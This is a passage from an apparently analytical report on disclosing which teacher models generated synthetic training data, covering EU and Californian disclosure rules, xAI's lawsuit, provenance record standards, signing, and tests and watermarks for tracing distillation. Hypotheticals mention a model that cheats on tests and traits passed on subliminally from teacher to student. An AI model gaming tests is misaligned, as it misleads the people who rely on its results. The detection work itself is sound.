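A provider could score 100% while disclosing little. A provider that answers "no" to the question about synthetic data has nothing more to fill in, and the researchers counted only the criteria that applied. They also graded the documents without access to the training data, so a false "no" could have scored full marks.

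Hugging Face lost points because it left out the field for teacher models on the market and put the information in the field for other models, which is easy to correct. Phi-4 is more troubling because synthetic data was central to how Microsoft built it. Microsoft's technical report on Phi-4 describes using synthetic data throughout training and acknowledges that earlier Phi models largely distilled GPT-4. But Microsoft has until August 2027 to publish a proper summary because the model came out before August 2025.

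Enforcement led providers to publish more summaries, but the summaries were not much better. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, counted 39 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published on 7 August. Many did not make clear whether a provider had done something or only "may" have done it, and the entries on synthetic data had similar problems. By early December, the lab's running list in *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026) included 80 summaries and another 46 models that appeared to need one but had none.

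The best grades on that list go to small European developers such as the French company Pleias. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 get a C and a D+. These grades are for whole documents, so they don't measure how well each company named its teacher models. In August the AI Accountability Lab had found only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax. DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance have since appeared on the list, and DeepSeek-V4 gets a D+ on both measures. The list still has no summaries from Alibaba or Moonshot, two of the companies that American agencies accuse of industrial-scale distillation. The lab notes, citing the news site Euractiv, that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

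### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 covers many companies that the EU threshold leaves out. Since 1 January 2026, it has applied to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in the state, and fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification. It has no minimum size or compute and no general exemption for open weights. B would have to publish a summary even if it had only fine-tuned Qwen. C would also have to publish one, but would only need to describe the data it used itself.

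AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) lists 12 items for the training data summary. The buyer must give the "sources or owners" of its datasets and state whether it bought or licensed them, which could in principle lead a reader to the seller. It must also disclose whether it used synthetic data generation, and it may explain why. The list does not require the buyer to name the model that generated the data.

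It is also unclear whether the dialogues meet the definition of synthetic data generation, a process in which "seed data are used to create artificial data" that share some of the seed data's statistical characteristics. This definition fits a hospital that makes artificial patient records from real ones better than it fits V, who sent A's model a prompt template. B could argue that V used no seed data, so the answer is "no". California could reply that the seed data was the text A's model learned from, because the dialogues reproduce its patterns. California's reading serves the law's purpose better, since B's would exclude most of the synthetic data that language-model developers use.

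For commissioned dialogues, B's EU summary would name A's model but need not mention V, while its Californian summary might name V but not A's model. In practice, the Californian summaries are too general for a researcher to identify both by combining the two. OpenAI's lists synthetic data as one broad source across all its systems, alongside public material, data from partners and information from users, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

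AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own. California would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

### xAI's challenge

On 29 December 2025, three days before the first deadline, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block the law. The company argues that its choice of training data is a trade secret and that forcing it to publish this information takes its property without compensation. It also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech and is too vague to follow.

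District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. On xAI's property claim, he found only general allegations and no proof of particular datasets or processes that disclosure would expose (AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*). He treated the summaries as commercial speech, which the state can regulate more easily than political or artistic speech, and thought the law would probably meet the lower standard. California could still lose the case. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes the judge as seeing "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but a company that wants a law suspended before trial normally has to show that it is likely to win.

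Its competitors' compliance weakens xAI's property claim. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without apparent difficulty. If California accepts summaries as general as theirs, xAI will struggle to identify a secret it would lose. Such general summaries also make the law less useful to B and C, because they may not identify the teacher models. xAI's best argument concerns older models. AB 2013 covers systems released since January 2022, which was before the law passed, so xAI can argue that it built some of them expecting their data to stay confidential.

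The federal appeals court for the western states heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question is fair, because the law lists 12 items that summaries must include but does not limit them to those items. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The case before Judge Bernal is on hold until it does, but the law remains in force.

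The same appeals court recently let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked the state's disclosure rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). It could likewise uphold only some of AB 2013's disclosure items. A broad ruling for xAI would matter more because it could also threaten any future American law that required developers to name the models that generated their training data.

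### Lawful sources in China

China regulates where training data comes from but doesn't require public summaries. Article 7 of its 2023 interim measures on generative AI services requires providers that serve the public in mainland China to use data and foundation models from lawful sources. Under Article 19, regulators who inspect a service can make its provider explain the source, scale and type of its training data.

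The measures do not define a lawful source. If a Chinese developer bought transfer-station logs that contained personal information, the source would be hard to defend as lawful, because the programmers never agreed to the sale. The answer is less clear for dialogues that a vendor generated through its own account in breach of A's terms, since the vendor broke a contract but may not have broken any law. Chinese regulators defended distillation in the Chengdu talks, so they are unlikely to read the article in A's favour.

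A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 is more specific about purchases. Under it, a provider that buys training data needs a legally valid contract and has to check the seller's commitments and evidence about the data's source, quality and security. If the seller can't supply them, the provider should not use the data. B would therefore have to ask V the questions any careful buyer should ask. But the public would not see V's answers, and a commitment about the source might not name the exact model unless B insisted.

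### Who needs the teacher's name

Trade secrecy is a poor reason for V to withhold the teacher model's name from B, because V can disclose it under a duty of confidence, as it would its prompts and filters. V may be withholding the name because A's terms forbade the sale, and trade secret law is not meant to hide a breach of contract. An EU duty to name the teacher in ready-made datasets would probably lead some vendors to choose teachers whose developers permit training on their outputs. Others would lie about the teacher, and B would face the penalty for a false summary because B published it.

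Developers have a stronger case for keeping information from competitors than from other readers. In its appeal, xAI argues that rivals could learn which data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. They would also learn something from the name of a teacher model, for example that B considers A's model the best source of customer-service dialogues. However, they would learn far more from the prompts, the filters and the proportions in which B mixed its data. The EU template requires none of these, and the European Commission expressly excluded the exact mix.

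Few members of the public would use the name, but researchers could. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by an advocacy group that supports California in the appeal, makes a related argument about weapons. It argues that removing certain training data may be the best protection against misuse, and that without disclosure nobody outside the company can tell whether the developer has done so. For inherited traits, published names would be most useful after someone finds a fault. If A discovered that one of its models cheated on tests, anyone could search the summaries for models trained on its outputs and test those first. That benefit seems to outweigh the small commercial value of keeping the name secret, and the recipe can stay confidential.

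### What a name leaves out

C needs more information than even a complete entry in section 2.5 would provide. The section requires the model's name but, unlike the model-dependencies field, does not mention the version, and traits can differ between versions. The link to the teacher's own summary may not identify the version either, because one summary can cover several models. The AI Accountability Lab criticised Google for publishing a single document for a family of models that it had trained in significantly different ways.

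The teacher's name also does not reveal its base model, unless its developer has disclosed that. C might see that B's model is built on Qwen and its teacher is A's assistant, and conclude that the two are unrelated. If A had also built its assistant on Qwen without disclosing it, the risk of subliminal transfer would be much higher than C thought. The template does not require B to describe the system prompt either. In the owl experiment, the teacher would have been named as GPT-4.1 nano with or without the instruction to love owls, so the owl-loving student and its control would have had the same entry.

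A teacher model may itself have been trained on another model's output. C can trace this chain from one summary to the next, but only as far as the first model whose developer bought ready-made data, fell below the compute threshold or published nothing.

Finally, B could publish A's name in good faith and still be wrong, if V's reseller had secretly switched models. The template has no field for evidence, such as V's invoices from A or a signed record of the requests.

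## Provenance standards for datasets and models

V could use a provenance record to supply the evidence that the EU template leaves out. This is a file that describes where a dataset or model came from and how its maker produced it. Several organisations publish formats for these records, but most suit data that people collected or software that people wrote. They handle licences and dates well but have few fields for facts about a model that generated text.

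### What a record for generated data needs

The record should state the facts that a careful buyer would ask V to warrant: the teacher's exact version and base model, the system prompt, the filters, the version of A's terms that applied, and any separate permission from A. If A has not disclosed the base model, V should say so in the record.

It should also give the sampling settings, which control how software picks each token from the teacher's probabilities. A low temperature, for example, makes the teacher's most probable words appear even more often, and the number-list experiments showed that such frequencies can carry part of a trait. B also needs the settings to generate comparable dialogues with a second teacher for a controlled test.

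To tie the record to one exact set of files, V adds a cryptographic hash of each, a short code that software computes from the file's contents. A record for V's dataset might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```
dataset:         customer-service dialogues, version 1.0
maker:           V, 3-9 March 2026
files:           dialogues.jsonl   SHA-256 7d1e...c409
                 prompts.txt       SHA-256 52ab...19f0 (buyers only)
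                 tests.pdf         SHA-256 e83c...07d5
teacher model:   A-Assistant, version 4.1.2
access:          V's own account with A; buyers may see the invoices
teacher's base:  A has not disclosed it
sampling:        temperature 0.8, top-p 0.95
filters:         55,400 dialogues generated; V removed 3,200 with
                 format errors and 2,200 duplicates
other models:    none
teacher's terms: A's commercial terms of 1 February 2026, and A's
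                 written permission to sell the output for training
tests:           rudeness, preference for a courier company
```

The top-p setting limited the software's choice to the most likely tokens that together had 95% of the probability. prompts.txt contains the system prompt and all the templates.

### How the existing standards compare

No widely used standard has a dedicated place for every item in this record. In the table, "yes" means the standard has a field or a defined link type that fits the item, and "partly" means the item would have to go into a general description.

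| Standard | Teacher model | System prompt | Sampling settings | Filters | Teacher's ancestry | Teacher's terms | File hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets and model cards | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Data & Trust Alliance / OASIS | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| NIST draft | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| SPDX 3.0.1 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
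| CycloneDX 1.7 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Croissant 1.1 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| C2PA 2 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |

Datasheets for datasets and model cards began as research proposals in 2018, and no single body maintains them. Both are lists of questions that developers answer in prose, so a developer can include any information, but software can check very little of it.

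NIST, the American standards agency, plans to make this kind of documentation more uniform by submitting the draft templates in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) to the international standards process. One field covers the software that generated any synthetic data and the share of the dataset that is synthetic. Another covers a model's lineage and expressly mentions distillation. The draft only recommends the first field and makes the second optional, so B could leave both empty and still truthfully claim to conform. Cryptographic signatures are also optional.

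The draft also lets anyone write a "profile", an extension for a particular use that adds compulsory fields. A profile for generated data could require the teacher model's version, the prompt and the sampling settings, even if NIST did not change the main template.

The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, proposed eight kinds of metadata, including generation method and lineage (*Leading Corporations Introduce Data Provenance Standards*, 2023). OASIS (2025), a standards organisation, then announced a committee to develop the work further, with support from Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat. The committee's first draft is dated 7 May 2026, and OASIS asked for comments by 12 June (*Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01*, 2026).

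Bobbit, the committee's co-chair, lists the baseline fields in *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, and the table follows her list. She describes fields for a dataset's source, format, method, licence and permitted uses, but none for a teacher model or prompt. V could therefore write "generated by AI" under method without telling B which AI.

SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for a bill of materials, a list of the components in a piece of software. The Linux Foundation hosts SPDX, which now also covers AI models and datasets (SPDX, 2024). ISO has a draft international standard based on SPDX version 3. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software-security foundation. Its machine-learning bill of materials can combine a model card with hashes and a list of the models it was derived from.

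SPDX is good at recording relationships, such as which model generated a dataset and which datasets a model was trained on. It is less suited to recording sampling settings. The hyperparameter field in its example record holds the number of training passes, so V would have to put the temperature in a general description.

SPDX's *Dataset* profile requires both a declared licence, which the uploader states, and a concluded licence, which the person writing the record believes applies after checking. If a developer downloads a dataset labelled MIT that contains outputs from a model with stricter terms, the developer can record the conflict instead of copying the label. SPDX also distinguishes between "none" and "no assertion", and any field for a teacher model should do the same.

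Croissant comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers. *Croissant 1.1* (2026) added links that show a dataset's sources, the process that produced it, and the person or program responsible. One example in the *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) attributes a set of labels to "SyntheticDataGenerator-v1.2", so V could name its teacher in the same way. Croissant can also attach machine-readable usage conditions. These restrain only people whose software checks them, although MLCommons says they make Croissant an "active enforcer" of data governance.

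C2PA, from a coalition that includes Adobe and Microsoft, is mainly for pictures, video and audio. It is the only standard in the table that defines a type for prompts, because its designers wanted viewers to see how someone made an AI image. Developers rarely use it for training data.

The UK Data Service's *Minimal documentation standard for synthetic data collections* calls for recording the date of generation, the person or team responsible, and any existing models that informed the process. It mainly concerns artificial versions of real research datasets, whose users most need to know which real data the generator started from.

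### How hashing and signing work

A hash function turns a file of any size into a code of fixed length. SHA-256, which most of these standards support, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published a way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 code. If the code for B's copy of the dialogues matches the one in V's record, B can be confident that it has the file the record describes.

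People have to use the right hash function and check the result. The opening example in MLCommons' specification has 32-character codes in its SHA-256 fields. That is the length of an MD5 code. MD5 is an older function, and researchers have long been able to make different files with the same MD5 code.

A hash alone does not protect B from someone who replaces both the file and the record. For that, V has to sign them. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a scheme from the Open Source Security Foundation that covers models and related files, including datasets. V could use it as follows:

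1. V's software computes a hash of each file, including the provenance record.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, called a manifest.
3. V signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only V should have. The signature is another number, which the software computes from the manifest and the key.
4. V sends B the files and, separately, a signature file that includes the manifest.
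5. B uses V's public key, which anyone may know, to check the signature. B's software then recomputes every hash and compares it with the manifest.

If someone changes one refund deadline in one dialogue, the file's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. If they also change the manifest, its signature is no longer valid. The scheme assumes that nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key.

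B also has to know that the public key is V's. Under Maruseac and colleagues' scheme, V can show this with a certificate from an authority that B trusts, or with Sigstore, a service that ties a temporary key to an account V already has, such as an email account. V can also sign its own certificate, but an impostor could do the same using V's name, so B should then get the key directly from V.

### What a valid signature shows

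If the check succeeds, B knows that the files haven't changed since someone signed them. If the key really is V's and nobody has stolen it, B also knows that V signed them, but the record could still be false.

Suppose V bought access from a reseller that secretly substituted Qwen2.5-7B for A's model. V writes "A-Assistant, version 4.1.2" in the record and signs it in good faith. Every hash matches and the signature is valid, but the most important line in the record is wrong. B can still claim under the warranty, and the signature helps because V will find it hard to deny having made the statement.

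In security engineering, an attestation is a signed statement about a particular file, such as how someone built it, that identifies the file by its hash. A contributor to the model-signing project, ralphbean, distinguishes the signature on the model's files from attestations about how its developer built it and from a bill of materials. He also asks whether the main signature should include hashes of the other documents. V's signature should, because if V signed only the dialogues, someone could replace the record with a more flattering one and the signature would remain valid.

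B needs evidence from someone other than V to check whether the record is true. A is best placed to provide it because it knows which model answered each request. A could sign a receipt for each response that states the model's version and includes hashes of the prompt and the answer. V would pass on the receipts with the original answers, and a reseller that had substituted Qwen could not produce these receipts. Receipts for 55,400 short answers would cost very little, but a developer that forbids training on its outputs has no reason to make them easier to sell as training data. The receipts also would not show what V did to the answers afterwards, so B would have to rely on V's logs or an auditor to check the filtering.

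### Following the record to C

Suppose now that everything in V's record is true. B fine-tunes Qwen2.5-7B on the dialogues and writes a record for its own model, which includes the hash of V's record. C adapts B's model and does the same with B's record. C can then trace its model back:

```
C's model     <- B's model, version 2
B's model     <- Qwen2.5-7B
              <- V's dialogues, version 1.0
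V's dialogues <- A-Assistant, version 4.1.2
A-Assistant   <- base model unknown
```

C learns much more from this than from B's page on Hugging Face, which links only to Qwen. But C still can't tell whether A also built its assistant on Qwen, which would make inherited traits more likely. No later company can find this out unless A discloses its base model.

C also has to sign its own model, because B's signature covers B's weights and C has changed them. Even a harmless change such as quantisation produces a different hash, so a failed check against B's signature shows that the file differs from B's, but not whether someone compressed or sabotaged it.

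Mixing datasets also hides which source each dialogue came from. Suppose B shuffles V's 50,000 dialogues together with 450,000 from nine other sources. The combined file has a new hash, and V's hash matches nothing in it. B can list all ten sources in its record, but if C later finds a suspicious dialogue, C cannot tell which teacher model generated it.

B can avoid this by labelling each dialogue with its teacher. MLCommons shows how to do something similar for images, where each label names the person who wrote it. OASIS's *Call for Participation* says its committee aims to describe data "down to database, table, and column levels". Column-level descriptions would not separate V's dialogues from the others, because they would be in different rows of the same column. If B had another model reword the dialogues, each label would need to name both models.

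Records also can't reveal a trait that nobody has tested for. V's tests covered rudeness and a preference for a courier company. If C's customers discover that the model cheats on tests, every statement in V's record may still be true. The records would help C investigate by narrowing the possible sources to Qwen, A-Assistant and C's own data.

C could then tell V, but V's record does not list everyone who used the dialogues. Records link each model back to its sources, so warning other developers would require V's customer list or a hub that can search records for V's hash. NIST's draft would then require V to add a risk analysis to its record if harm has been "publicly documented and traced to this dataset or similar datasets". This requirement would apply only to makers who want to claim that they conform to the draft.

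### How complete records are in practice

Croissant has the largest reported use, with metadata on 700,000 datasets, according to MLCommons. Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML all include it. But a hub can create Croissant metadata automatically from a dataset's existing description, and the specification recommends but doesn't require the new provenance links. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many uploaders have explained where their data came from.

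NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle has also adopted the signing scheme. These signatures protect a model's files, but Maruseac and colleagues described metadata about the sources of training data as a planned addition, so a signed model may have no record of its teacher models.

Studies of dataset hubs suggest that most documentation is incomplete. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had a card with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. An obscure upload of Claude's reasoning is therefore more likely to have an incomplete card. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre et al., 2023) audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular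 hosting sites omitted the licence over 70% of the time. Neither result shows how often makers of synthetic data disclose their prompts and sampling settings, but such disclosure is probably even rarer.

IBM was more positive after testing the Data & Trust Alliance's standards internally. *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) describes how staff with varying experience filled in the fields for several kinds of dataset and ethics specialists then checked the answers. IBM found that it could approve datasets faster. However, it had helped write the standards, published no figures and acknowledged that other changes made at the same time contributed.

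When IBM staff had trouble with the form, the cause was usually unclear wording rather than a lack of expertise. IBM also recommended asking which privacy tools someone had used, rather than whether the data was anonymous, because the second question requires legal judgment. The same applies to generated data, since V can reliably say which model wrote it and with what prompt, but can only guess whether it is free of hidden traits.

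### Cost and secrecy

Amironesei and Dunietz accept that thorough documentation takes more time and money and can delay a release, but they add that it can save effort later. For V, most of the record-keeping should take little effort, because the program that sends 55,400 requests to A already contains the prompts and settings and can save the model version as it runs. Reconstructing these facts a year later would be much harder, especially if A had retired the model by then.

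The burden is heavier for someone who merges several old models whose makers kept no records, such as the uploader of the merged Llama model with 19 ancestors. Requiring that uploader to investigate all 19 would probably just discourage them from publishing anything. A more reasonable rule would require them to list the models they merged directly and mark everything else as unknown.

V's need for secrecy is a more serious objection. Its prompts may be its most valuable asset, since a rival with the same prompts and an account with A could produce much the same dialogues. In its draft, NIST advises leaving proprietary information out of public documentation and expects customers and regulators to receive fuller versions. V could do this by publishing the teacher's name, the settings and the filters, and giving the prompts only to buyers bound to keep them confidential. C would then have to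 rely on B, or on an independent tester whom V allowed to read the prompts.

Hashing makes this arrangement safer for buyers. V can publish the hash of its secret prompt file on the day of the sale. If a dispute arises three years later, V has to produce a file that matches, so it can't quietly remove an instruction to favour one courier. If the prompt is short, a rival could hash thousands of likely prompts until one matched, so V should add a long random string to the file before hashing it.

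## Tests that infer a model's ancestry

When V's record is missing or false, an investigator can look for traces of the teacher in B's model. Some tests compare two models' weights, and others compare their writing. A developer can also hide a statistical mark in its model's text and later look for that mark in other models. A comparison of weights can show that B started from Qwen2.5-7B, but not that B then trained on dialogues from A's model.

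### Comparing weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether two models started training from independent random weights. The test works because the order of the units inside a model's layers is arbitrary. Swapping two units in a layer, along with the weights attached to them, doesn't change the model's answers. Similar units would therefore be in the same positions in two separately trained models only by chance, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order.

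The tester needs both models' weights. In the basic version, the tester measures how similar the two sets are, then repeatedly shuffles one model's units at random and measures again. If k of T shuffled copies are at least as similar to the other model as the unshuffled one is, the result is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{T+1}$$

The test's result is a p-value, the probability of seeing a match at least as close as the one observed if the models were independent. If none of 99 shuffled copies matches as well as the original, p is 0.01. A faster version pairs the most similar units in the two models, checks whether they come in the same order, and can give far smaller p-values.

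Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same shape as Llama 2, and it found all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on 750 billion more tokens than its parent. A second method works on models of different shapes, and it traced the layers of Llama 3.2-3B to Llama 3.1-8B. Its results behaved like p-values on 141 independent pairs, but no one has proved that they always will.

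Shared training data cannot cause a false positive in the basic test, because the test depends only on the models' random starting weights. It therefore also treats a distilled student as independent of its teacher. It would link DeepSeek's small R1 models to Qwen or Llama but not to R1. It could still help C judge the risk of subliminal transfer by showing whether A's assistant and B's model share a base. A could let an auditor confidentially compare its weights with Qwen's and publish only the result.

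Other tests look for a parent without using the suspect's weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) uses only queries and works if a fine-tuned model's answers stay close to its parent's. *Stemma* (2026) needs the possible parent's token probabilities but only text from the suspect. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) returns a list of likely relatives instead of a single name. With two true relatives among 50 candidates and a permitted error rate of 5%, the list included the true relatives 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average.

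### Recognising a teacher's style

A classifier can learn to recognise which model wrote a text. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier trained on several models' answers to the same prompts. Shuffling the words in each answer barely reduced its high accuracy, so much of the signal lies in the choice of words. Models not yet trained to converse are harder to tell apart. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier trained on a million texts from each model reached 85.0% accuracy, and a simpler one that only counted words reached 49.2%.

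If B suspects that a reseller substituted Qwen2.5-7B for A's model, it could run V's prompts through both models, train such a classifier on the results and apply it to the 50,000 dialogues in V's file. This is easier than testing a student model, because B has a large amount of the suspect text itself. But the classifier can only attribute the text to models that B thought to include.

A teacher's style is fainter in a student. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found that they could detect it much better by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. For each possible teacher, they compute

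$$\text{score} = \text{loss}_{\text{earlier version}} - \text{loss}_{\text{student}}$$

where each loss measures how badly a model predicts that teacher's answers. Suppose Qwen2.5-7B has a loss of 1.60 on answers from A's model and B's fine-tuned version has 1.30. The score for A's model is 0.30. On a rival teacher's answers the losses are 1.20 and 1.10, so the score is 0.10. B's model predicts the rival's text better, but so did Qwen before B touched it. B's training moved the model further toward A's, which makes A's the likelier teacher.

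The tester needs the student's token probabilities, a suitable earlier version of the student and answers from every candidate teacher. Rawat and colleagues identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students they had trained themselves, and from ten candidates for seven public models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In one small student, the signal appeared after 32 training examples.

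Those results apply only when the true teacher is on the list. The method did much worse when it also had to decide whether any candidate was the teacher. It was right 82.9% of the time when Rawat and colleagues had set its threshold using other students of the same teacher, but only 60.5% when they had not. Guessing would have scored 50%. Without such students, it also wrongly named a candidate in 5 of the 19 cases where the true teacher was missing from the list. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method never identified R1. This is a serious weakness because developers of proprietary models often withhold the reasoning.

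Some of the paper's p-values are as small as 10⁻¹²¹. Each p-value is the chance that the true teacher would lead on so many prompts if every candidate were equally likely to lead on each one. Values this small rule out luck in the choice of prompts, but the resemblance could still have other causes, such as shared training data.

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires only text from the student and the candidate teachers. It replaces each word with its part of speech and counts short sequences such as article, adjective, noun. It discards sequences that all the candidates use about equally often, then checks whether the student is unusually close to one candidate, given how close the candidates are to each other. An earlier method, from *Who Taught You That?* (2025), also used parts of speech,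 but it classified each answer separately and always named a teacher.

Jang and colleagues tested twelve public models that other developers had made by further training two of DeepSeek's R1 students. Their method traced all twelve to R1, both on mathematics and on ordinary conversation. Rawat and colleagues' method also traced all twelve on mathematics when given the original base model, but it traced none on one set of conversation prompts and four on another. When given the already distilled parent instead, it traced three on mathematics and two on conversation. Jang and colleagues' perfect score is less impressive because all twelve models share one teacher and descend from two parents. They also warn that successive releases of a teacher may produce text too similar to tell apart, so their method might not reveal which version of A's model V used.

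Two other tests avoid some of these requirements. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) describes a test that uses the student's weights but not the teacher's. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) trains stand-in models to imitate the student and the teacher, then compares which internal components the stand-ins use for different kinds of prompt.

### Watermarks that survive training

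In one common kind of watermark, the developer's software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to select, say, a quarter of the vocabulary, and makes those tokens slightly more probable. The selection changes with the preceding tokens, so a reader notices nothing. Someone with the key can count the favoured tokens. In 1,000 tokens of unmarked text, about 250 would be favoured by chance, and a count of 300 or more would occur in about one in 5,000 such texts.

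Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a student model trained on watermarked text picks up a weak form of the watermark. They called such text radioactive. They had a Llama 2 model write 100,000 watermarked instructions and answers, mixed these with unmarked ones in various proportions, and trained the original Llama on the mixtures. With access to the student's weights, they detected the watermark at p < 10⁻⁵ when 5% of the training data carried it, even without knowing which texts the student had seen. They needed about 10% if they could only query the student, while 1% was enough if they knew the exact texts.

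Sander and colleagues also found that their test could give false alarms. The tester's prompts contain marked text, and a model can repeat phrases from its prompt. Before the researchers excluded such repetitions, models that had never trained on marked text gave average p-values below 10⁻³⁰. Afterwards, the p-values averaged close to 0.5, as expected. A tiny p-value is therefore weak evidence unless the tester has shown that the procedure gives ordinary p-values for models that never trained on marked text. *TextSeal* (2026) reports such a check for a newer watermark. Across a million unmarked Wikipedia passages, the false-alarm rate never exceeded the stated rate. That check tested for marks in text, which are easier to detect than traces of them in a student model.

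Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) have the best results so far for a test that only queries the student, in *Watermark Basins*. They use the student's answers to compute a gradient, the direction in which training on those answers would move the weights of a separate small model. They do the same for the teacher's text under the real key and 999 decoy keys, and remove the directions that unmarked models share. Then they rank the keys by how closely each one's gradient matches the student's. If the real key ranks first of the 1,000, the p-value is 0.001.

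The tests covered 1,200 student models, trained from 24 base models, for each version of the watermark. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the new method detected 79% of students when the mark depended on one preceding token, compared with 29% for Sander and colleagues' method. When the mark depended on three preceding tokens, the detection rates were 45% and 1.3%. All the training text in these tests carried the mark. When 10% or less of the text was marked, the new method did no better than chance. It also failed when students trained on mathematics answered chat prompts. An investigator looking for A's mark in B's model should therefore use prompts on the subject of A's data, such as late parcels.

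Further fine-tuning on unmarked text can also weaken the mark in a model's answers. After such fine-tuning in one of Chang and colleagues' experiments, their method detected almost no students, but a test with access to the weights and the original training text still detected at least 82%. If C fine-tunes B's model, A may not find its mark by querying C's service but may still find it in C's weights, especially if A has a copy of V's file.

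A student model can acquire the mark even without being trained on the teacher's text. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) reports that students acquired a mark from a judge model's scores alone, and that it remained detectable after further training.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced in August that future Claude models would mark their text with a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, models launched in the EU since 2 August have done this from launch. Chang and colleagues detected at least 96% of student models trained on SynthID-marked text, at a 1% false-positive rate, although their teacher model was not Claude. Customer-service dialogues should hold a mark better than computer code, which often allows only one correct next token. The watermark cannot settle the allegations about Claude's outputs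 from before the summer, because nobody can add a mark to text that a model has already written.

| Test | What the tester needs | Best result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both models' weights | All 69 related pairs found | All distillation from outputs |
| Rawat and colleagues | Student's probabilities, its earlier version, candidates' answers | Right teacher for 26 of 26 students | Teachers that hide their reasoning |
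| Jang and colleagues | Text from the student and candidates | Right teacher for 12 of 12 descendants | Differences between similar teachers |
| Sander and colleagues | Watermark key, student's weights | p < 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked data | Text without the mark |
| Chang and colleagues | Watermark key, teacher, text from the student | 79% found at 0.1% false positives | Small shares of marked data |

### When most models are innocent

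Suppose A tests 1,000 models, 20 of which were trained on its outputs. If the test has 95% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate, it will correctly flag about 19 of those 20 models and wrongly flag about 20 of the other 980.

$$0.95 \times 20 = 19 \qquad\qquad 0.02 \times 980 = 19.6$$

A gets 19 true positives and about 20 false ones, so a developer whose model is flagged is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty, even though the test sounds excellent.

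Laboratory results can hide this problem. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a trial with 100 marked students and 100 unmarked ones, and acknowledges that real proportions may differ. In such a trial, A's test would produce 95 true alarms and only two false ones.

For screening, a low false-positive rate matters more than high sensitivity. With Chang and colleagues' best figures, 79% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate, A would find about 16 of the 20 students and accuse one innocent developer. The false-positive rate also has to hold for the models A tests. A method that wrongly flagged 5 in 19, as Rawat and colleagues' did with unfamiliar teachers, would give A about 258 false alarms.

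The same result is more convincing when A already has a reason to suspect B. If V's invoices and A's logs put the probability that B trained on A's outputs at 50%, a positive result from the 95% test would raise it to about 98%. A second test also helps, but only if it would not make the same mistake as the first. Two tests of writing style, for example, could both wrongly flag a model that shares public training data with A's.

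### Shared data, several teachers and long chains

Two developers' models might resemble each other because both trained on the same public set of dialogues written by GPT-4o, even if neither model learned from the other. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found a similar problem in tests of whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Those tests often flagged texts that only resembled the training data, and an accused developer could demonstrate this to a jury.

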